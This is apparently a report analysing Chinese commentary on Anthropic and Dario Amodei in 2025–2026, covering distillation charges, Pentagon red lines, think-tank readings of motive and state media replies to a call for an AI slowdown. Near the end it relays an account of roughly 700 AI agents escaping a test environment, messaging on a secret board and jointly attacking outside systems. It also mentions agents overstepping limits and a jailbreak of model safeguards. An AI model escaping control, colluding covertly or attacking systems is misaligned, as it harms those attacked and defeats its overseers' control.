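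The reply that circulated most widely among them came from another engineer, who agreed with Amodei on many technical points. The engineer agreed that DeepSeek had combined known methods with excellent engineering rather than invented a new kind of AI, and that any well-funded team could have reached the same point. He or she also accepted that export controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but argued that AI gradually spreads everywhere, like energy or cloud computing, whereas a few states can withhold nuclear weapons from others. Controls might therefore change the speed of the race without deciding the result.

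The disagreement is about how much a delay matters. If AI develops like cloud computing, a country that gets it two years late loses some money, but if AI soon helps build its own successors, as Amodei expects, a two-year lead could give the leader a permanent advantage. The engineer's rebuttal mentions Amodei's scenario of a self-reinforcing American lead, but dismisses it on the grounds that the spread of AI is already irreversible, whether one country leads or two. The rebuttal is about power, as Amodei's argument about DeepSeek mainly was, and doesn't mention accidents or loss of control.

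A longer attack, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, described Amodei's essay as, in effect, a "declaration of war". It contrasted the essay with one from a few months earlier, in which he had imagined AI curing disease and reducing poverty, and called the change hypocritical. According to the article, many Chinese AI practitioners had said publicly overnight that they no longer respected him. Anthropic's models had until then been popular with many Chinese developers, so the reaction seems to have included some disappointment.

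The author also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by suggesting that DeepSeek had 50,000 restricted chips while insisting that export controls worked. This charge is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei feared a China with millions of advanced chips, and controls that let through tens of thousands could still prevent that. The commercial argument is better. Whatever he believed about China, Amodei had a financial reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. At the time, Anthropic had no reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), and it charged some of the highest prices in the industry, while DeepSeek charged some of the lowest.

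### "The thief crying thief"

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract results from its Claude models. The three had generated more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). On the same day, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on military use of Claude. The company refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, President Trump cut the company off from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Washington had previously kept for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

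According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Chinese social media users enjoyed the irony that Anthropic, the company that had done most to present China as a threat, was about to share a label with Huawei. On distillation, many commentators used the idiom 贼喊捉贼, "the thief crying thief", which describes a culprit who accuses someone else to divert suspicion.

Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an article for investors, argues that Anthropic objected to copying only when it was the one being copied, and accused only Chinese firms. Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books to train its models. AI companies everywhere use distillation, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when laboratories make smaller versions of their own models. Elon Musk made a similar criticism of Anthropic,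 mocking the Chinese laboratories for stealing what Anthropic had already stolen from human programmers.

American journalists made the charge too, and people don't have to be Chinese nationalists to find Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek ironic. Tangermann used the line "They robbed the robbers" in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*.

The irony does not settle whether the three laboratories broke the rules. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the case in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and standard practice begins, and the accounts matter more to that question than the books do. Companies routinely shrink their own models, but opening 24,000 accounts under false pretences, as Anthropic alleged, is harder to defend as routine. Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded when Deep News published its article, which stressed that the evidence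 came from Anthropic alone. Anthropic had also warned that distilled models could lose their safeguards and end up in military and surveillance systems. Deep News quoted this warning but did not answer it, and returned to the double standard.

36Kr, a Chinese business and technology outlet, suspected that Anthropic had timed the accusation to impress the Pentagon and save its contract. The dates fit this explanation, but Anthropic's other actions fit it less well. Anthropic could have kept its contracts by dropping its two conditions, but it chose to lose them. It had also banned Chinese-owned customers the previous September, long before it needed Hegseth's goodwill.

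Anthropic's claim that it could trace suspicious requests to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories also raised the question of whether to trust American products. The Guanxin column at Guancha, a Shanghai news and commentary site, called the claim the best advertisement open-source AI had ever had, because a company that could identify researchers this way could watch and punish any customer. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies can see the same kind of data when customers use models on the companies' servers. Customers avoid this monitoring only if they download an open model and run it themselves.

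### Red lines in both directions

Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), a different column on the same site, defended Anthropic as consistent. It argued that Amodei's real fear was of highly capable AI without limits, whoever controlled it. The column conceded that Anthropic had joined America's campaign against Chinese technology by using the language of national security, but said the company started from a worry about the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the column's account, Anthropic therefore "draws red lines in both directions", accusing Chinese firms of distillation and also refusing the American military unlimited use of its models.

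The column explains the Pentagon dispute more convincingly than 36Kr does, but it is too generous about Amodei's views. He fears misuse by others too, but he puts the Chinese Communist Party first in his list of threats. The column would be a fair summary of Wallstreetcn's edited translation of his essay, which puts democracies at the top of that list. It is not known which version the columnist read, if either.

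Other writers thought Anthropic's sincerity hardly mattered. TMTPost, a business and technology outlet, wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics end up under "the wheels of power". According to ChinaTalk, many people in China had seen the United States as a place where a safety-minded company could resist the state, and the blacklisting badly damaged that idea. A Chinese reader could fully believe Amodei's warnings about AI and still conclude that a company the US president can punish within a week has little say over what America does with the technology.

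### What readers were reacting to

Many Chinese readers saw the argument about AI risk without the passages that treat their government as the enemy. Duff sees an opportunity in this, because Western writers can reach a large Chinese audience without trying, and participants in Track II dialogues (talks between experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments) can probably skip the basics and discuss concrete rules. That seems right for the technical argument, but a Chinese participant who knows Amodei only from Wallstreetcn's translation has read half of his case for chip controls. The translation keeps his argument that the controls would give democracies time to build AI more carefully, but omits his explanation of why he fears the Chinese Communist Party in particular. Such a reader would have some reason to attribute Amodei's focus on China to commercial interests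 or national rivalry.

In late January, Chinese technology outlets were presenting Amodei as a thoughtful man with an important warning. Four weeks later, commentators were calling his company a thief. His opinion of the party had not changed, and most of the January coverage had not mentioned it. But Anthropic had now made an accusation against three of China's best-known AI companies, after already banning Chinese-owned customers and lobbying for chip controls for years. The timing suggests that in February Anthropic's actions did more to anger Chinese commentators than its description of the party, which many of their readers had probably never seen. The comparison is rough, because Guancha and 36Kr have different writers and readers from AI Era.

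## How do Chinese think tanks explain the motives behind Western safety advocacy?

The commentators who called Anthropic a thief in February were reacting to a single accusation. In June, scholars at Chinese universities asked more broadly why a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI would ask everyone to slow down. Chinese answers tend to be that the advocates want to make money, want to preserve American dominance, or are sincere but depend on a government with different aims.

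The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai has made the most detailed attempt to explain these motives, in two analyses of Anthropic published in mid-June 2026. Yao Xu, a researcher there, co-wrote both. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing write more about how the Chinese and US governments could still cooperate than about motives.

### What Anthropic asked for

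On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. They warned of recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and train their own successors with little human help. Claude already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, as Fortune (2026) noted, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Clark and Favaro thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Quartz (2026) described them as asking for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down together.

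Yao and four colleagues replied on 17 June in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In their opening summary, which goes further than the original, Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and calls on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. SiliconANGLE attributes the two-year estimate to Clark and reports that he and Favaro did not consider the outcome inevitable. Clark and Favaro had also asked only for the option of a pause.

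Later in the analysis, Yao and colleagues explain the proposal more accurately than the opening summary does. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, and wanted well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had. That would have to include Chinese laboratories. Some of the criticism in the analysis still fits the opening summary better than the proposal itself.

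### A warning three days after a stock-market filing

The commercial argument is based on the timing of Anthropic's warning. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and three days later it published the warning. Yao and colleagues argue that safety is what sets Anthropic apart from its competitors, so a reminder of it just before the listing could raise the share price. They also point out that the evidence of danger serves as advertising. The fact that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code may alarm the public, but it will also show investors that the product works.

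The dates are right, but they are weak evidence of motive. A company growing this fast is rarely far from some financial milestone, so a suspicious reader could have found one in most months. Calling for a slowdown is also an odd way to raise an AI company's valuation. On 14 September, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) covered the Chinese reply to Amodei's next appeal. The Associated Press, which published it, also reported that day that AI stocks had plunged after the calls for a slowdown. The argument about advertising is stronger, because Anthropic gains from impressive figures whether or not anyone intended it to.

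Yao and colleagues add that Amodei did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and that some commentators find his change of heart suspicious. But their analysis also offers a more innocent explanation. They report that in March 2024 models could complete, with 50% reliability, only tasks that take people about four minutes, and that this had since grown to about 12 hours. Someone could reasonably have thought a pause premature in 2023 and sensible in 2026. The timing fits the suspicious explanation too, because a pause suits a company better once it is ahead.

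American writers were the first to connect the warning with the listing. Fortune did so the day after the warning appeared, in an article that Yao and colleagues cite. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* is ruder than anything from Fudan and describes a "flywheel of marketing and FOMO that leads to an IPO".

### Spies and red lines

Anthropic's dealings with the American military give the Fudan analysts more evidence to cite. They say that in July 2025 Claude became the first frontier model the US government authorised for its classified networks. In April 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk. On 5 June, the day after Anthropic published its warning, the Financial Times reported that the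 company had sent six engineers to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a company can't easily do this and also call for a global pause on safety grounds without losing authority. They don't say who the targets might be, though doing so would have helped their case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* suggests they are "presumably" China and Iran.

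This is good evidence that Anthropic has taken a side, but much weaker evidence that its fears are fake. The work fits Amodei's published views on using AI against autocracies, but it is still a serious obstacle to his proposal. A Chinese official considering joint checks on data centres will want to know whether the company that suggested them also helps American spies break into Chinese networks.

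Yao and colleagues are less persuasive about Anthropic's two red lines, the limits on military use that led to its break with the Pentagon. They argue that both limits mainly protect Americans, and cite Steven Murdoch of University College London, who told the Guardian that Anthropic defines safety rather narrowly. They are right about surveillance, because the company ruled out only the mass surveillance of Americans at home. But as they describe it, the ban on putting Claude into fully autonomous weapons applies regardless of the target's nationality, and foreigners are presumably most at risk from American autonomous weapons.

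They also interpret Anthropic's refusal to drop the red lines as image-building, though they report that the company expected the resulting restrictions to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company might pay that much for its reputation. But if they treat both working for the military and refusing to work for it as evidence of image-building, it is hard to see what Anthropic could do that they would consider sincere.

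### Can anyone check a pause?

In their section on verification, Yao and colleagues mostly discuss whether a pause would work. They argue that inspectors can see missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can't easily detect a better algorithm. There are also no agreed standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out. Several new generations of models could appear while a treaty was being negotiated. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic called AI harder to verify than nuclear arms, so they can hardly accuse it of hiding the problem.

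Two of their supporting points are weaker. They cite the Pentagon's 1 May agreements with eight technology companies as a sign that AI is disappearing into classified networks, but those agreements are about using models, while a pause would limit developing them. They also say that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups advancing the technology, but very few of those groups have the computing power to train a frontier model. Beijing's objection to American chip controls also suggests that small laboratories cannot easily reach the frontier.

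On 9 June, five days after the warning, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Yao and colleagues call this a misalignment with Anthropic's appeal to halt frontier research. But a company that wants a joint pause can keep working until there is one, so the release would be a contradiction only if Anthropic had asked everyone to stop immediately. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* summarises Anthropic's position as a demand that frontier companies "should be ready to slow down".

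The analysts identify a real weakness when they write that Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause and did not clearly commit to slowing its own work as much as others slowed theirs. A company that makes its restraint depend on a verification system that does not exist can sound responsible for years without giving anything up. Anthropic's plan to bring officials, scientists and competitors together to work out how a pause could function is some evidence of good faith, though holding meetings requires little of the company.

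Yao and colleagues list a Time article that, judging by its web address, is about Anthropic dropping its "flagship safety pledge", but they never discuss this. Chinese readers would learn more about the company's reliability from an abandoned promise than from the timing of a share sale.

### American critics in a Chinese argument

All 24 references in the analysis are to American or British sources, which supply much of its criticism. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that Anthropic spreads fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Sam Altman has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

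These critics at least address motive. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI, called the report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) also disputes that self-improving software would become an all-powerful system. If they are right, Anthropic has misjudged how close the danger is, but it could still sincerely fear that danger. Yao and colleagues combine technical doubts with doubts about motive in one passage, so readers may take Marcus's and LeCun's criticisms as evidence of Anthropic's bad faith.

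The borrowing shows that suspicion of Anthropic is not unique to China. It also means that the Fudan analysis adds little independent support, since it repeats a charge that also appeared in Fortune. Yao and colleagues are selective, too, and quote no outside expert who supported the proposal, although they could have found some. The critics they do quote have their own aims. Sacks, for example, has complained that Anthropic's advocacy hurts American start-ups, which is not a Chinese grievance.

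### Safety rules as a barrier to competitors

The other analysis from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), replies to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Yao and Guo Borui published the reply on 15 June, four days after the essay. They list only two sources, Amodei's essay and a statement by Anthropic.

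Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing under its own safety policy, so Yao and Guo infer that a legal requirement would cost it little, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would struggle to comply. Anthropic's past spending on safety would then give it an advantage over its competitors.

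The idea is plausible, since businesses sometimes lobby for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. But Yao and Guo give no figures for the cost of testing, and they pay little attention to the computing threshold above which tests would be required. A university laboratory that couldn't afford the tests probably couldn't afford enough computing power to reach the threshold either. The rule would most hurt companies that can afford to train a very large model but have little experience of testing one.

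Even if Anthropic would benefit from the rule, that does not show why it wants it. A company that believed in testing would also start before the law required it, and would then want a law so that less careful competitors couldn't undercut it. Yao and Guo may be right that Amodei wrote partly for investors when he listed the state laws Anthropic has supported and praised the trust that oversees the company, but he would also have reason to mention these to persuade legislators.

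Their best evidence was an order the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay. It required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company objected that the government's concern was a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a limited trick for getting round the safeguards, and that competing models could do the same things.

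Yao and Guo think Anthropic was protecting its reputation before a listing. It looks awkward that Amodei asked for a government able to stop dangerous models and Anthropic then played down the danger of its own. But Anthropic obeyed the order, which restricted exports on vague security grounds and was very different from the independent testing Amodei had proposed. In their 17 June analysis, Yao and his co-authors joked that President Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the call for a pause closely and decided to act in time.

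### Courting Washington

Yao and Guo also accuse Amodei of trying to repair his relations with the Trump administration after the quarrel over the red lines. As evidence, they cite his support for chip controls and for a US-led coalition of democracies, and his proposal to ban the "domestic use of fully autonomous weapons". The word "domestic" supports a stronger criticism than any the centre makes of Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic's limit on Claude applied to fully autonomous weapons in general, but Amodei's proposed law would leave the United States free to use them abroad, so readers outside America have reason to ask whether he has their safety in mind.

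Amodei's position on chips supports their theory less well. He was asking for strict controls more than a year before the Pentagon turned against his company, and executives who want a president's favor don't usually attack his decisions in public, as Amodei did with the H200 decision. He was more hawkish than the White House on this issue, so a wish to please it can't be the whole explanation.

Yao and Guo concede that Anthropic's politics are bad for business, which they treat as a miscalculation. A company that sells worldwide has little to gain from dividing the world into blocs, and the Commerce Department's order showed that loyalty to Washington brings no protection. They do not discuss the possibility that Amodei accepted the harm to the business because he believes what he writes about China.

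### What Tsinghua's scholars say instead

*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published in May shortly before Trump visited Beijing, describes safety as one of the few areas in which the two countries could still work together. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), worries that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She criticizes Washington's habit of treating AI as a contest to win. If officials interpret every advance as a threat, she argues, cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

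Xiao does not accuse people who warn about AI of bad faith. She reports from her own experience that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by members of the CISS project. Each institution has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. But people who join such dialogues are likely to favour cooperation already, which biases her sample. Xiao is also writing partly for foreigners. She asks only Washington to change its mindset, says that China has repeatedly shown itself open to talks, and does not mention anything Beijing might do differently.

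By September the two governments had agreed to hold official talks, and Xiao made her case again in *Foreign Policy*. In the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), she noted that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's normally quiet Liang Wenfeng, were talking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence. In the English version, which CISS also published, she suggested that the talks begin with misuse by criminals, terrorists and others outside government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had suggested much the same in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

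Her colleague Sun Chenghao has also argued for more cooperation. In May, Sun (2026) pointed in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* to the constructive progress the two countries had made even as their technological competition intensified, including a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. After Amodei's September essay, however, Sun remarked that the line between seeking regulation and seeking advantage had blurred. This is a milder charge than Fudan's, because it allows that Amodei might want both. Castillo and Chan quote a similar doubt from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank. If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

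Other academics explain the lack of cooperation without accusing anyone of lying. Qi Haotian of Peking University, who also contributed to the CISS collection, sorts international dealings over AI by how serious a risk is and how easily people can recognise it. Qi (2025) argues in *超越二元论* that countries and companies judge the same risk differently, and so differ in how much they want to cooperate and what precautions they take. On this view, an American who fears a runaway AI and a Chinese official who mainly fears falling behind could both be honest and still fail to agree.

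### What each explanation implies for Beijing

Many Chinese scholars focus more on American power than on Anthropic's finances. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based forum, describes a widespread Chinese belief that Washington uses security as a cover for a plan to contain China. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong, traces the containment campaign to the restrictions on Huawei under the first Trump administration. Anyone who starts from that history is likely to see a safety advocate's request for chip controls as part of the same campaign.

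Scholars who hold this view do not necessarily reject cooperation. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University describe American AI policy as driven by national security and increasingly stripped of ethics, but in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025) they still see considerable room for joint work on safety, technical standards and the spread of AI weapons. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, accuse the United States of using military AI to preserve its hegemony, then advise China to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules and looking for common interests with Washington. Their advice resembles Amodei's in combining an arms buildup against a dangerous rival with negotiation, though they don't call for cutting off America's chip supply.

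The three common explanations of motive have different consequences for a Chinese official who has to answer an offer.

| Explanation | Where it appears | What it would mean for a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial: warnings attract investors, and safety rules burden competitors | Both Fudan analyses | Anthropic will support it while ahead and may lose interest if it falls behind |
| Hegemonic: safety is a respectable name for containment | China-US Focus; in part, Yao and Guo | It would preserve the American lead, so China should refuse or ask for chips in return |
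| Sincere but captive: the fear is real, but Washington decides what happens | TMTPost's comments on the Pentagon dispute; Fudan's account of the Commerce Department's order, minus the sincerity | Anthropic can't deliver it, so Beijing should deal with the US government |

The commercial explanation has since reached a wider public. In September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) used much the same evidence against Amodei, Altman and Musk, including their preparations for stock-market listings.

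The best cases for comparing the explanations are those where Anthropic's profits, the government's wishes and the company's stated beliefs conflicted. Neither greed nor loyalty to Washington explains the red lines well, and greed is also a poor explanation for the ban on Chinese-owned customers. The idea that Anthropic is sincere but captive fits the red lines and the Commerce Department's order, but it doesn't explain Amodei's request for an embargo, which nobody forced him to make.

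A simpler explanation is that Amodei fears both advanced AI and the Chinese Communist Party, and has asked for measures against each. The Fudan analysts do not consider it. They describe his coalition in terms of shared values and American strategy, and leave out what he says the party might do with powerful AI. To weigh the explanation properly, they would have to repeat his charges against the party and ask whether he had reason to believe them, and publishing that would be risky for a scholar in Shanghai.

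## How did the Chinese state and its media answer the September 2026 call to slow down?

Chinese state media had been criticising Anthropic for more than three months when Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and much of their coverage of the essay repeated those complaints. They gave far less attention to its new proposal that American laboratories should hold themselves back.

### The build-up, May to early September

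On 30 May, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, replied to *2028*, the paper in which Anthropic asked Washington to widen the US lead. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) described the company's three requests correctly but discussed its motives instead of the requests' merits. They thought Anthropic wanted to belittle its Chinese rivals, have the US government weaken them, and sell more abroad. Their main evidence was that generating 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) reportedly cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. They also noted that Anthropic was advertising for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and suggested that it cut its prices instead.

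A company with prices like these has reason to fear cheap competitors. But Liang and Hu described the bad future Anthropic warned of only as one where the two countries were roughly equal and China's strength in practical applications put it ahead. They left out the surveillance and hacking that Anthropic expected from the party, so their readers saw a company worried only about losing customers.

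Hu Dingkun, one of the two writers, returned to the subject on 8 July, after the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the United States the "superhero" of AI and China the "super villain". In his commentary, Hu presented Washington's new limits on who could use the best American models as "America First" in the name of safety. He also cited reports that the US military had used a model from Musk's xAI in operations that struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He ended by asking the two countries to manage AI's risks together.

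Two weeks later the *Global Times* adopted a comparison from an opinion article in the *New York Times*, which had suggested that Americans were treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons and the Chinese were treating it like nuclear energy. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) called the comparison interesting, if not quite exact. It argued that Americans who think of AI as a weapon assume that only a monopoly can keep them safe and that a rival's progress is always their loss. The Chinese text also states that China does not deny the risks of AI and wants to keep the technology under control. Xiakedao, a commentary account of the *People's Daily* overseas edition, put the same comparison in a headline on 27 July.

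The comparison helps the *Global Times* less than its writers seem to think. Countries do share nuclear reactors, but under inspection and with tight limits on equipment that could also make bombs. That arrangement looks more like export controls than open-source software. The *Global Times* also argued that controls would fail because copying a model costs almost nothing, but someone worried about terrorists could use the same fact to argue against publishing powerful models at all.

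The industry ministry made a more practical complaint. Before the end of July, it named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a serious security risk. According to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the social media account linked to the state broadcaster, the ministry warned that the tool could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Hu Dingkun had already mentioned reports of surveillance code aimed at Chinese users. Anthropic bans customers in China and needs some way to tell where users are. The code may have served that purpose, but this would do little to reassure a Chinese company whose engineers used the tool.

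On 27 July the commerce ministry answered American threats to investigate and punish Chinese companies for distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the reply as the government's first direct response to the charge that Moonshot AI had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry called the threats "AI hegemonism" (人工智能霸权主义). It argued that some Chinese models were already ahead of their American rivals and that others had come out at almost the same time. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while insisting that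 distillation was common in both countries.

The August commentaries were more personal. On August 13 China.com.cn, a state news portal, warned in a headline against American companies that disturb global cooperation on AI for private gain. On August 30 Yuyuan Tantian contrasted Amodei's grand vision of an AI future with the opposition and suspicion Anthropic faced. It reported that 39% of the world's developers used Claude Code, then asked how "a company convinced that it was saving humanity" had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. The question was hostile, but Yuyuan Tantian assumed that Anthropic's people believe in their mission.

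### A threat and an offer from the commerce ministry

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The foreign ministry's Mao Ning rejected the accusation, and The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that she credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry replied on 9 September at greater length and more angrily. In the Chinese text, it accused Washington of tying the interests of a few companies to national security and using powerful state agencies to interfere in ordinary business. It also complained that unnamed American AI companies put sweeping regional restrictions in their user agreements, which fits Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

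Near the end, the spokesperson changed tone and said that the industry was at a critical stage, with new risks constantly appearing, and that two great powers should deal with them responsibly. The spokesperson added that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI and that China was ready for "constructive and professional" discussions. In the next sentence, the spokesperson promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies.

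The ministry therefore combined a threat with an offer three days before Amodei did. Anyone who dismisses his offer because it came with a threat has the same reason to be wary of the ministry's. One important difference is that China would retaliate only if Washington acted first, while Amodei wants the chip controls whatever China does.

### The first replies to the essay

The first prominent reply to the essay was a *Global Times* commentary of 13 September, with a headline about America's "tech right" and its Cold War script. "Tech right" is an odd label for Amodei, since President Trump had cut his company off from federal contracts that year. The Associated Press and Reuters both called the piece an editorial. But a copy posted by *Beijing Daily* is not marked as one and credits only the *Global Times* social media account, so the commentary may carry less weight than foreign readers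 assumed.

The commentary is more accurate than its headline. It says Amodei wanted to end sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation, and better protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. It also explains that he wanted to widen the gap first and then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The writer accepts that AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls these a problem for all of humanity.

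Two of the charges don't hold up. Guarding model weights against hackers takes nothing from a company that isn't stealing them, so it is strange to call it containment. The writer also accuses Amodei of trying to shut China out of global AI governance, one paragraph after reporting that he wanted to negotiate with China. The writer makes a better argument at the end, that China is too large a supplier of AI for anyone to leave out and that splitting the industry would make accidents more likely. Amodei also thinks that a global slowdown needs China. They disagree about whether he can ask for China's help while cutting off its supply of chips.

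Just after midnight, the *Global Times* published a news report with comments from three experts. Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and correctly quoted Amodei's hope of widening the American lead. They quoted another passage less carefully, writing that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The full phrase, according to Castillo and Chan, is "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Amodei was comparing China only with other autocracies, but the shortened quotation reads like praise for Chinese technology.

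The experts focused on motive. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan said the fear could benefit AI companies commercially, because once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. That raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry, he said. He still thought the long-term risks should be taken seriously.

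Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told the paper that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage from Chinese open-source models. This was harsher than her essays on cooperation, which accuse nobody of bad faith. But she also said that his remarks reflected "multiple considerations, including commercial ones", which allows that he may also be sincerely concerned about safety.

### What the foreign ministry was asked

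Chinese outlets gave different versions of the question a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 14 September. Yicai, a financial news outlet that relied on the state broadcaster, wrote only that the journalist had asked about American companies calling China's AI a threat. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version, the journalist first mentioned that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow down, then cited Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead and asked for the ministry's view.

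If Xinhua's version is right, Guo had a chance to reject the slowdown and did not take it. The longer question also makes it harder to tell what he meant by "all kinds of threat narratives". He probably meant the supposed threat from China, because he went straight on to talk about confrontation and vicious competition. But Xinhua's Chinese headline refers to "AI threat narratives" (人工智能威胁叙事), which could also cover warnings about the technology itself. The ambiguity therefore comes at least partly from the Chinese wording, and not only from the English translation, "fear-mongering".

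The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to clarify the ministry's view of the slowdown and to say how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. Guancha reported that he began by saying China had noted the remarks of people in the American industry. Diplomats commonly say they have "noted" something to acknowledge it without agreeing or objecting.

Some state-linked journalists treated the essay as news. On the 15th, The Paper asked in a headline whether AI would now slow down. Its article opened with recent cases of AI agents overstepping their limits and a former Anthropic employee's warning of an AI catastrophe, which was much more neutral than a Cold War framing.

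### Hu Xijin changes his mind, up to a point

Hu Xijin edited the *Global Times* until 2021 and remains one of China's best-known nationalist commentators. He now writes on his own accounts and speaks for himself. In two columns on the essay, published about 20 hours apart, he gave conflicting views of Amodei's motives.

In the first column, on the evening of 13 September, Hu called Amodei an "AI madman" and wrote that he had not suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility towards humanity but had run into a problem he couldn't solve. Hu recounted the Hugging Face incident, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, exchanged 70,000 messages on a secret board and attacked outside systems together, working on their own for almost two months before the company stepped in. He also wrote that AI's self-improvement had begun to run out of control, which overstates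 Amodei's point that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

Hu compared American AI to an enormous brain on a feeble body. He argued that it gets bored and makes trouble because it lacks the electricity, factories and everyday uses that would keep it busy. Chinese AI, in his view, is healthier because it has developed in banks, power grids and hospitals. This is a poor account of AI safety, since he gives no reason why an agent that works in a hospital should be easier to control.

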